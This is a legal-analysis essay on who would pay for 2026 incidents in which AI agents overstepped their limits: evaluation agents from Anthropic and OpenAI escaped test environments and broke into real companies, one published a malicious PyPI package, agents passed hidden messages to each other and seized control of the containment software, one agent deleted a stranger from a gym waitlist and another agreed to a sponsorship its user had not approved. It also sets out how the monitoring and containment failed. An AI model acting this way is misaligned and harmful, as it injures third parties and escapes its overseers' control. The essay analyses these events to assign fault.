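Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the model that its surroundings were simulated and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed.

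Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the review had missed.

| Model | What its written reasoning showed | Did it stop? | What the victims lost |
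| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, one victim) | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise | No | Login details, several hundred rows of data and, in one run, a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It suspected that the internet was real, then decided that it was simulated | No | A security company's login details and access to its live database |
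| An internal research model | It took the systems for a simulation until it recognised a real company | Yes, after breaking in | Files, and control of some accounts |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It treated the systems as part of the exercise | No, though it had tried to abandon the task | Login details and one person's private information |

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional target. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all 433 users and described the users as real. It did not check whether anyone had authorised the attack. When researchers replayed key moments, the question of ownership or permission came up in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

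Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python code. Its earlier reasoning included the statement that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked logins that the model then used.

The research model began searching elsewhere when its practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. That may have been luck, because it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from the same moment.

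In the January run, the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, determined that the task had become impossible and tried to quit. The quit command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times. If either company had read that transcript promptly, it could have closed the connection before the other incidents, which began in April.

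### Whether the environment or the model failed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This description affects liability because it places the fault more in the test environment, which points towards Irregular, than in the model, which would point towards Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, broadly supports Anthropic's reading, arguing that a model that attacks things inside what it takes for an exercise is doing what the exercise asked, and that the test lacked containment.

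Opus 4.7 does not fit this account well. In all four runs, it identified the company as real and carried on. A human tester who came across a live business with hundreds of users would have been careless not to stop and ask.

Anthropic has since withdrawn much of its July view. It now writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1%.

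A court would ask what Anthropic should have foreseen, not whether the model was reckless. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, its published reports on its models. It also ran these models without the filters that block hacking in its public products. In its favour, leaving out those filters is standard practice for such tests, and Anthropic had not found misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

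The incidents were also rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But a developer that runs so many tests should expect rare failures, and a few were enough to harm three organisations.

Even if the failure were purely operational, Irregular would share the fault with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, to monitor runs as they happen, and to tell the model not to use the internet rather than that it has no internet access.

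Better instructions would have helped, but not reliably. In replays, a reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Closing the connection would have been a much stronger precaution, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents.

Irregular accepts that the connection should have been closed. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was available unintentionally and that staff missed a clash between their fictional company and a real web domain. They normally check for such clashes, but this domain was not widely known. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, chief executive Dan Lahav said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular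 fixed this the same day.

Irregular and Anthropic describe the model's instructions differently, which matters for fault. Irregular says they included the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts could be true if the instructions listed the addresses without forbidding access to others, but a court would want to see the text.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. It does not appear to have published findings yet. Its report could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, because nearly all the public evidence comes from two companies that would be defendants.

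### Who would pay the victim

No victim is known to have sued. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that none of the companies answered a question about possible legal action. The worked examples below therefore use illustrative figures for the victim's loss, the shares of fault and the settlement payments.

Suppose the company that Opus 4.7 attacked spent $400,000 investigating the break-in, notifying its users and replacing customers who left. A jury might put 60% of the fault on Anthropic, for the model, the open-ended prompt and the lack of monitoring, and 40% on Irregular, for the open connection and the name clash. Assume for now that the company was not at fault and that the economic loss rule does not bar its claim. The rule is less likely to bar this claim than one by PocketOS's car-rental customers, because the agent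 entered the company's own system and deleted data there.

Under California's rule for economic damages, the victim could collect the whole $400,000 from Anthropic, which could then claim $160,000 from Irregular in contribution. If Irregular could not pay, Anthropic would bear the full loss. Under several liability, Anthropic would owe only $240,000, and the victim would have to collect the rest from Irregular.

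The victim might avoid the limits of several liability by arguing that Anthropic is liable for its contractor's carelessness as well as its own. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make exceptions for work that is especially dangerous without precautions. Testing whether an unfiltered agent can hack seems like it could reasonably qualify. If the court agreed, Anthropic would owe Irregular's 40% share too.

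Irregular might not be able to pay if everyone affected made a claim. Constantin reports that, according to Irregular, the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all part of one issue. Several victims and four very large customers could therefore have claims against one much smaller supplier at the same time.

The overlap also complicates causation. Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. If investigators can tell from the logs whose agent deleted an account, they can separate that part of the loss. The cost of the investigation is harder to separate, because any one of the break-ins would have required it. Each developer could argue that the victim would have spent the money anyway. Courts generally reject that defence when each of several wrongful acts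 was enough on its own to cause the harm, since otherwise nobody would be liable.

The victim would also need evidence. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main record of it and reviewed that record only after an unrelated event. A victim would probably have to sue to see the full transcripts.

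### If one company settles, or has promised to pay

Suppose Irregular settles with the victim for $100,000. Under California's settlement statute, the victim's remaining claim against Anthropic falls by the amount paid, to $300,000. If a judge finds that the settlement was made in good faith, Anthropic also loses its right to contribution from Irregular, so it pays $60,000 more than its own share. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, the victim's claim would instead fall by Irregular's full $160,000 share. Anthropic would pay $240,000, and the victim would bear the $60,000 shortfall.

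California's good-faith test stops a defendant from settling for too little. In *Tech-Bilt v. Woodward-Clyde* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that a settlement should fall within a reasonable range of the settling party's likely share, allowing for its finances and insurance. A $100,000 payment against a likely share of $160,000 would probably pass, since people settle partly to pay less than they would after losing a trial. A $10,000 payment would probably fail unless Irregular had very little money.

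Anthropic might prefer to settle first, to keep its transcripts out of a public trial. Suppose it paid $300,000 for a release that covered only Anthropic. The victim could still sue Irregular, so under the Uniform Act Anthropic could recover nothing from Irregular. If the release covered both companies and the sum was reasonable, Anthropic could claim 40% of it, or $120,000, from Irregular.

The contract between the two companies is not public, but an indemnity in it could change all of this. If Irregular promised to cover any loss from a defect in its environment, Anthropic might recover everything it paid, up to any cap. In California, an express indemnity survives a good-faith settlement. But the state's courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own active negligence, which could include Anthropic's writing of the prompt. Many indemnity clauses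 also cover losses only to the extent that the supplier caused them, and a clause like that would bring back the 60–40 split.

Anthropic could instead have promised to indemnify Irregular. Security testers often ask clients for this because the client normally chooses what to attack. Under such a promise, Anthropic might have to bear the whole loss. The victim could still sue either company, because an indemnity only determines which of them pays in the end.

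### When weak security is the victim's own fault

Anthropic says the agents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Irregular writes that the domain several models attacked "lacked several common security practices". In a lawsuit, both companies would use these facts to argue that the victim was partly at fault.

They would have to prove that the victim took less care than a reasonable organisation in its position, and that better care would have prevented or reduced the loss. The harm must also be of the kind that the missing precaution guards against. This is easy to prove for a weak password, because passwords are meant to keep out intruders, including one nobody could have foreseen, such as a stray test agent.

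How much care is reasonable depends on the victim. A small company can't be expected to defend itself like a bank, but it can use strong passwords, and it has more reason to do so if it holds hundreds of people's data. The security company whose scanner ran the malicious package would face a higher standard, because handling hostile code is its business. It should probably have kept logins that an attacker could use away from the scanner. In its defence, it was scanning new packages for malware, and Anthropic's model had supplied the malware.

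Causation may be harder to prove. A persistent agent that meets a strong password might find another way in, so the defendants would have to show that better security would have stopped this agent, not just delayed it. The agent's use of basic techniques supports that argument. Anthropic also found that when researchers edited the target's output to include a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the target fell from about 69% to 23%. But a company had no reason in spring 2026 to post a warning for AI agents that reached its systems by mistake, so leaving one out was not careless.

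Data-breach suits usually treat weak security as a wrong to the people whose data was exposed. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole personal data on about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania health system and used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data, and that the thieves' crime did not automatically excuse the employer. Other states have been less willing to recognise such a duty. A target owner in Pennsylvania could sue Anthropic over an intrusion and also be sued by its own users over the same weak password.

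Courts have also considered weak security when two businesses dispute who should bear the loss from a hacker's theft. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and tricked a buyer into sending about $736,000 to the wrong bank. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether each side had taken ordinary care. If neither had, the loss would be divided according to their comparative fault. The dealer's email security was relevant even though the dealer had lost its cars and had not meant to harm anyone.

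### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

The airline Delta is making a much larger claim, and here too the victim's own systems are at issue. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, alleging that the company had not tested the update properly. CrowdStrike replied that other airlines had recovered much faster, and blamed Delta's older technology and its refusal of help.

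In May 2025, the judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass but narrowed its fraud claims. CrowdStrike had argued that the dispute belonged in contract law, where the contract's terms limited what CrowdStrike owed. The ruling did not decide whether Delta's allegations were true or how much of the loss was Delta's own fault.

Georgia bars a plaintiff that is 50% or more at fault from recovering damages. If a jury put 30% of the fault on Delta and accepted Delta's figure for its losses, Delta would recover $350 million before any contractual cap. At 50%, it would recover nothing on a claim covered by that rule. CrowdStrike's argument is partly about what Delta did after the crash, which a court could treat as a failure to limit the loss. Old technology already in place before the crash is more like the weak passwords in the Anthropic case.

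As CrowdStrike's customer, Delta had installed the software and could have negotiated over how updates arrived. The organisations in the Anthropic case had no such chance, which is a good reason to give them a smaller share of the fault.

### Whether a trespasser can blame an unlocked door

One could also argue that weak security should not count at all in dividing fault. Under the traditional rule, a victim's carelessness is no defence to an intentional wrong, and many states have kept this rule under comparative negligence. A burglar, for example, is no less liable because the front door was unlocked. The homeowner's carelessness puts only the homeowner at risk, and the burglar can avoid the harm by staying out.

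However, no one at Anthropic or Irregular meant to enter these systems, because both companies thought the agents were attacking practice machines. On this view, they resemble a driver who loses control and crashes through a rotten fence, and the owner's failure to repair the fence can count in dividing the fault.

A victim could answer by comparing Anthropic to a demolition crew that knocks down the wrong house. The crew has committed trespass even if it misread the address, because it meant to knock down the house in front of it. Similarly, Anthropic sent an agent to break into computers, and the agent broke into the wrong ones. Opus 4.7 even recognised that its target was a real company.

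The comparison probably fails under current law. The crew members are people, so the law can attribute their intentions to their employer, but a model has no legal intentions to attribute. To reach the same result, a court would have to treat the model's written reasoning as Anthropic's own knowledge, which would be a large step. Negligence seems to fit better, and it allows a court to consider the victim's security when dividing fault.

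The burglar argument still has some force in negligence under the Restatement's two factors. The victim left a weakness in its own system, while Anthropic and Irregular sent attacking software onto the internet, so assigning the victim 10% to 25% of the fault seems more reasonable than assigning it nearly half. A much higher share might be fair if the victim had known of earlier break-ins through the same weakness and done nothing.

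### What the victim would recover

The table applies three possible shares to the $400,000 loss. Anthropic and Irregular split the remaining fault in the same 60–40 proportion, and both can pay.

| Victim's share of fault | Anthropic's share | Irregular's share | Recovery under the pure rule | Recovery where fault above 50% bars the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
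| 25% | 45% | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 55% | 27% | 18% | $180,000 | $0 |

If the victim is 25% at fault, Anthropic pays $180,000 and Irregular pays $120,000 under both the pure and modified rules. At 55%, Anthropic still pays $108,000 and Irregular $72,000 under the pure rule, but neither pays anything under the modified rule. In a state that keeps contributory negligence, the victim would recover nothing even at 25%.

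Most threshold states compare the victim's share of fault with the defendants' combined share, but Wisconsin compares it with each defendant's share separately. Suppose the jury put 40% of the fault on the victim, 36% on Anthropic and 24% on Irregular. In most threshold states, the victim would recover $240,000. In Wisconsin, the victim would recover nothing, because it was more at fault than either defendant alone. Splitting the work between a developer and an outside tester would then protect both companies, even though together they bore most of the fault.

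## OpenAI and Hugging Face: one company in several roles, and the lawsuit that followed

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. The intrusion prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI had trained the models, built the environment and ordered the test, so it was the model developer, scaffold maker and user at once.

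The environment was a sandbox, an isolated set of machines that should have had no open route to the internet. Agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines, and they got out through flaws in it. OpenAI writes in its technical report of August 26 that agents then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

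### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report contains most of the facts a court would need to judge how careful the company was. Because OpenAI wrote the report itself, the admissions in it are more credible than the excuses.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12–26 | Agents left messages for one another in Artifactory, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this, but agents kept their access to Artifactory |
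| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the network | Staff traced the alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and staff discovered the takeover | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the known flaws, told JFrog and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Agents got out through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
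| July 16–20 | Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and an alert went off at OpenAI on July 19 | OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 and connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 |

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 is probably the most damaging fact against it. Two days earlier, its staff had found that agents had taken over software meant to help contain them. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed every flaw it knew about and that nobody could have predicted the next one. But it had just learned that these agents could find flaws nobody knew about, so a careful company would have planned for another one, even without knowing its details.

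OpenAI also writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. This explains the mistake but does not excuse it, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs.

The agents ran without the classifiers, or filters, that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products. They also lacked the products' standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove the filters, since it wanted to measure the most its models could do. After the incident, it found that its production scaffold and instructions could cut by a factor of more than 100 the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure. Like the deletion delay in Railway's dashboard, these safeguards existed before the accident, so a plaintiff could use them to show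 what precautions were feasible.

Reading an agent's written reasoning does not lower its score, so the need to measure peak ability does not explain the weak monitoring. OpenAI already monitored reasoning, but mainly for its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. With that estimate, OpenAI comes close to conceding that weak monitoring was a cause of the break-in, although it improved the system with hindsight.

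The alert on July 19 came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the break-in.

OpenAI also made mistakes as a developer. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI had also trained that model to be highly persistent. Some of the tasks in the test may have had no honest solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

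### What remains for JFrog and Hugging Face

In June, JFrog's Artifactory software accepted a forged credential and granted administrator rights, which a jury could reasonably see as a careless programming error. But the July escape used a separate flaw that nobody had found before, so JFrog had no chance to fix it. OpenAI had first reported a vulnerability to JFrog only two days before the escape.

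JFrog also sells a package store, and OpenAI chose to use it as part of a barrier around agents trained to be persistent and tested for hacking. Hugging Face would struggle to show that JFrog owed it a duty of care, for much the same reason that PocketOS's car-rental customers would struggle against Railway. If OpenAI paid Hugging Face and then sought contribution from JFrog, JFrog would probably point to a liability cap in its contract with OpenAI. A small share of fault for JFrog, perhaps 5%, seems right.

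Hugging Face had weaknesses too. According to OpenAI, a hostile upload made its servers disclose some of their own logins. Agents then went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Good security should confine an intruder for longer. The agents also found 14 working user logins in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The users were careless, but a host could look for such logins and cancel them.

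Hugging Face has good arguments against being blamed. The attack was large, involving about 700 agents according to both lawsuits over the incident. Hugging Face also detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. And OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which would make it awkward to tell a jury that Hugging Face had neglected its security. The organisations in Anthropic's case are easier to blame because they had weak passwords. For Hugging Face, a 10% share of the fault seems reasonable, and zero is possible.

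### Adding one company's shares together

Pennsylvania, like Texas, generally makes a defendant liable for the whole recoverable loss only if its share of fault reaches a threshold, which is 60% in Pennsylvania. A company that fills several roles is much more likely to reach that threshold.

In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the Pennsylvania Superior Court added two defendants' shares of fault together. A man struck a pedestrian while driving a car that his wife's employer had provided to her, and the pedestrian suffered a severe brain injury. The jury awarded about $12.9 million and put 36% of the fault on the driver, 19% on his wife and 45% on her employer. Neither the wife nor the employer alone reached the 60% at which a defendant can owe the whole award. The court combined their shares because the employer was legally responsible for the wife's negligence. At 64%, the employer owed the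 whole award instead of its own $5.8 million.

The court in *Spencer* combined the fault of two different people. OpenAI's case is simpler because one company filled all three roles, so the jury would probably assign it a single percentage. That percentage might be lower than the combined shares of three separate companies. For example, the decision to resume testing could count against both the scaffold maker and the user if they were separate companies, but OpenAI made that decision only once.

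Suppose, for illustration, that Hugging Face lost $2,000,000 and a jury put 10% of the fault on Hugging Face, 5% on JFrog and 85% on OpenAI (25% for training the model, 30% for building the environment and 30% for running the tests). The table compares OpenAI, under Pennsylvania's rule, with three imaginary companies that each have one of its roles.

| Who fails to pay | Hugging Face collects if three companies divide the roles | Hugging Face collects if OpenAI fills all three |
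| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| JFrog | $1,700,000 | $1,800,000 |
| The company that ran the tests | $1,200,000 | $100,000 |

When OpenAI fills all the roles, it must cover JFrog's $100,000 if JFrog cannot pay. The last row shows that if the one main defendant goes bankrupt, the victim can recover only JFrog's small share. This risk is minor with OpenAI and a $2,000,000 loss, but it could be serious with a start-up that trains and runs its own agents.

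Combining OpenAI's roles matters less in California, because liability for economic loss there is joint whatever the percentages. In Wisconsin, combining them could decide whether the victim gets anything. Suppose the jury put 35% of the fault on Hugging Face, 5% on JFrog and 20% on each of OpenAI's three roles. Hugging Face would recover nothing if three separate companies had filled those roles, because it would be more at fault than any of them. Its claim against OpenAI would survive if the three shares were combined into 60%.

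A developer might therefore put its testing in a separate subsidiary. *Spencer* would not automatically defeat this arrangement, because owning a subsidiary does not usually make a parent company liable for the subsidiary's negligence. The victim would have to show that the parent was itself careless, or that it controlled the subsidiary's work closely enough to be responsible for it.

A company that fills every role can also less plausibly claim that it did not know about a problem. OpenAI knew from its own systems that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it controlled whether the tests resumed. It also cannot blame anyone else for the instructions, the permissions or the missing monitoring.

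### The nonprofit's lawsuit and the state's

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face has not joined the lawsuit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

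LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. It forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone else's computer to be accessed in that way. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. But only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under section 502, and LASST is neither.

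It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the hack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, as long as the organisation was pursuing its existing mission and not preparing the lawsuit. The doctors' group in that case had spent at least 200 hours. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST chose to do this work and that it briefs people about AI risks anyway.

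LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. This court order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. A judge could grant or refuse it without assigning a percentage of fault to anyone. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

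California then brought a broader case. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been investigating the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

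According to Xinhua, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. If he proves this, OpenAI will find it harder to describe the Hugging Face break-in as a freak event. How much harder would depend on when the other incidents happened and when OpenAI learned of them.

California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company discovered the break-in. Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In its August report, OpenAI writes that it had its own alert on July 19 and that its staff found stolen Hugging Face logins the next day, before they contacted Hugging Face about them. The difference affects OpenAI's credibility more than its share of fault, because in both accounts it noticed only after the break-in was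 over.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In a negligence case, other labs' practices would be relevant evidence, but courts can find that a whole industry has been careless. The comparison could also hurt OpenAI, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee.

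The state's case will not divide Hugging Face's loss either. The state is asking for court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. With two defendants, the total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, or $3,500,000 if each of 700 agents did. The penalty would go to public funds, and carelessness by Hugging Face would not reduce it.

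The two lawsuits could still help Hugging Face if it sued later. Under California law, a company that fully litigates an issue and loses usually cannot contest the same issue against a new opponent. A final finding that OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face's computers would therefore decide much of Hugging Face's own claim. Hugging Face would not get this benefit if the cases settled without such a finding. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either case.

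### What AB 316 takes away

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California act that added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code and has applied since January 1, 2026. Under the act, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defence, that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove every element of the claim, because the act does not make anyone automatically liable. The act expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

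This fits well with how courts already divide fault. OpenAI could still ask a jury to assign a percentage of fault to JFrog or Hugging Face, because both are entities. It could not reduce its share by blaming the agents, which are neither persons nor entities. In the venue example, assigning 20% of the fault to the agent would have left the victim unable to collect $200,000. In California, AB 316 should prevent that result.

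The act has an even stronger effect when one company fills several roles. A model developer that sells to others can argue that the user gave a reckless instruction, and the user can reply that the developer trained a reckless model. OpenAI cannot make either argument because it is both the developer and the user.

Defendants still have some room to raise an agent's autonomy when they argue about foreseeability. They cannot use the defence that the agent acted on its own, but they can argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do, and the same evidence supports both arguments. A judge could let the jury hear how the agent behaved but instruct it that autonomy alone excuses nobody. The distinction may matter little for OpenAI, because the events of May and June make it hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

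AB 316 also applies less clearly to LASST's lawsuit than it would to one by Hugging Face. The act concerns harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff", and LASST's harm is lost staff time. OpenAI could argue, without mentioning autonomy, that LASST's own decision caused that loss.

### Whose knowledge counts

If Hugging Face sued, section 502 would be useful because it lets a computer's owner recover losses, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything. Hugging Face would not have to overcome the economic loss rule, as it would in a negligence claim, but it would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

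LASST alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

In a report cited by LASST, METR, the evaluator also examining Anthropic's incidents, found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Bot Mutiny reports that another agent's reasoning described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". But as in Anthropic's case, a court probably could not treat a model's reasoning as the company's own knowledge. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it. LASST's statement that OpenAI is responsible for "the conduct of its agents" obscures this point,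 because in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else.

Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A trading program had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because of a fault on the exchange, and the court had to decide whether the trader knew of the mistake. It looked at what the programmer had known and intended. That program followed fixed rules, so the programmer could know in advance what it would do, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule for the agents to break into Hugging Face.

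The remaining question is what OpenAI's staff knew. American courts treat willful blindness as knowledge when a person believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. LASST can point to the staff who saw agents reach the internet in May, the advice in June not to stop the test, and the resumption on July 7. OpenAI can answer that it blocked the known flaws and reported one to JFrog, which people who wanted to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do. On the public evidence, OpenAI's conduct looks more like serious negligence than willful blindness. Internal messages could change that assessment, and the state's subpoena may already have produced some.

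AB 316 probably does not fill this gap. It removes a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove knowledge. LASST could argue that "nobody here knew" amounts to saying that the AI acted autonomously. But that reading would make anyone who runs an agent strictly liable under a statute about knowing misconduct, and the legislature would probably have said so explicitly if it had wanted such a large change.

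Whether OpenAI acted knowingly also affects how much Hugging Face's own carelessness would reduce its recovery. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face's illustrative 10% share of the fault would reduce a $2,000,000 recovery to $1,800,000. California courts generally do not let an intentional wrongdoer reduce its liability because the victim was negligent, and section 502 contains no comparative-fault rule. So if OpenAI acted knowingly, Hugging Face would have a good argument for the full $2,000,000. If a jury had put 35% of the fault on Hugging Face, the difference between the two recoveries would be $700,000.

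Recklessness falls between these cases. In *Sorensen v. Allred* (1980), a California appeal court held that juries may compare a plaintiff's negligence with a defendant's willful misconduct, which includes conduct in reckless disregard of a likely injury. So if a jury found that OpenAI's staff had recklessly ignored the danger without knowing of any unauthorised access, Hugging Face's share of the fault would probably still reduce its damages.

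## The fitness class and the Davos sponsorship: what the user asked for and what the agent did

OpenAI had chosen to run a hacking test, so it could not easily claim that its instruction was harmless. In two other cases from 2026, users made everyday requests and left their agents to decide how to carry them out. A man in Melbourne asked his agent to get him into a gym class, and the agent allegedly removed a stranger from the waitlist. A founder in San Francisco wanted to speak at Davos, and his agent agreed to a sponsorship that he could not afford.

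### The stranger on the waitlist

The gym incident happened in April 2026. Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins first reported it on August 10 for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which calls the user Andrew. He sent instructions through WhatsApp to OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report.

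The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and did so. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a full class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. In a reply quoted in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent said the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

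Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The system did check a customer's identity when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, so only the stranger could rejoin the waitlist, and only at the back. Andrew then had the agent draft an email about the flaw to the company that made the booking software, and he approved it, but nobody appears to have told the stranger.

The Next Web puts the cancellation before Andrew asked to move up, while SigmaLive and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) put it after. His share of the fault depends heavily on which order is right. The story also rests largely on Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that some readers doubted the story because he sells AI products.

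### The sponsorship agreed overnight

Cade Metz reported the Davos case in the New York Times in March 2026 (reprinted in The Star, *AI agents*, 2026). One evening in January, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up, asked Tasklet, an agent made by Shortwave, to arrange a speech at the World Economic Forum. While Heyneman slept, the agent texted people connected with the event and tried to negotiate a speaking spot, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet.

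By morning, the agent had agreed with a Swiss businessman that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Metz writes that this went against Heyneman's original instructions. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*). Nobody has published Heyneman's full prompt, so it is hard to tell whether it contained any.

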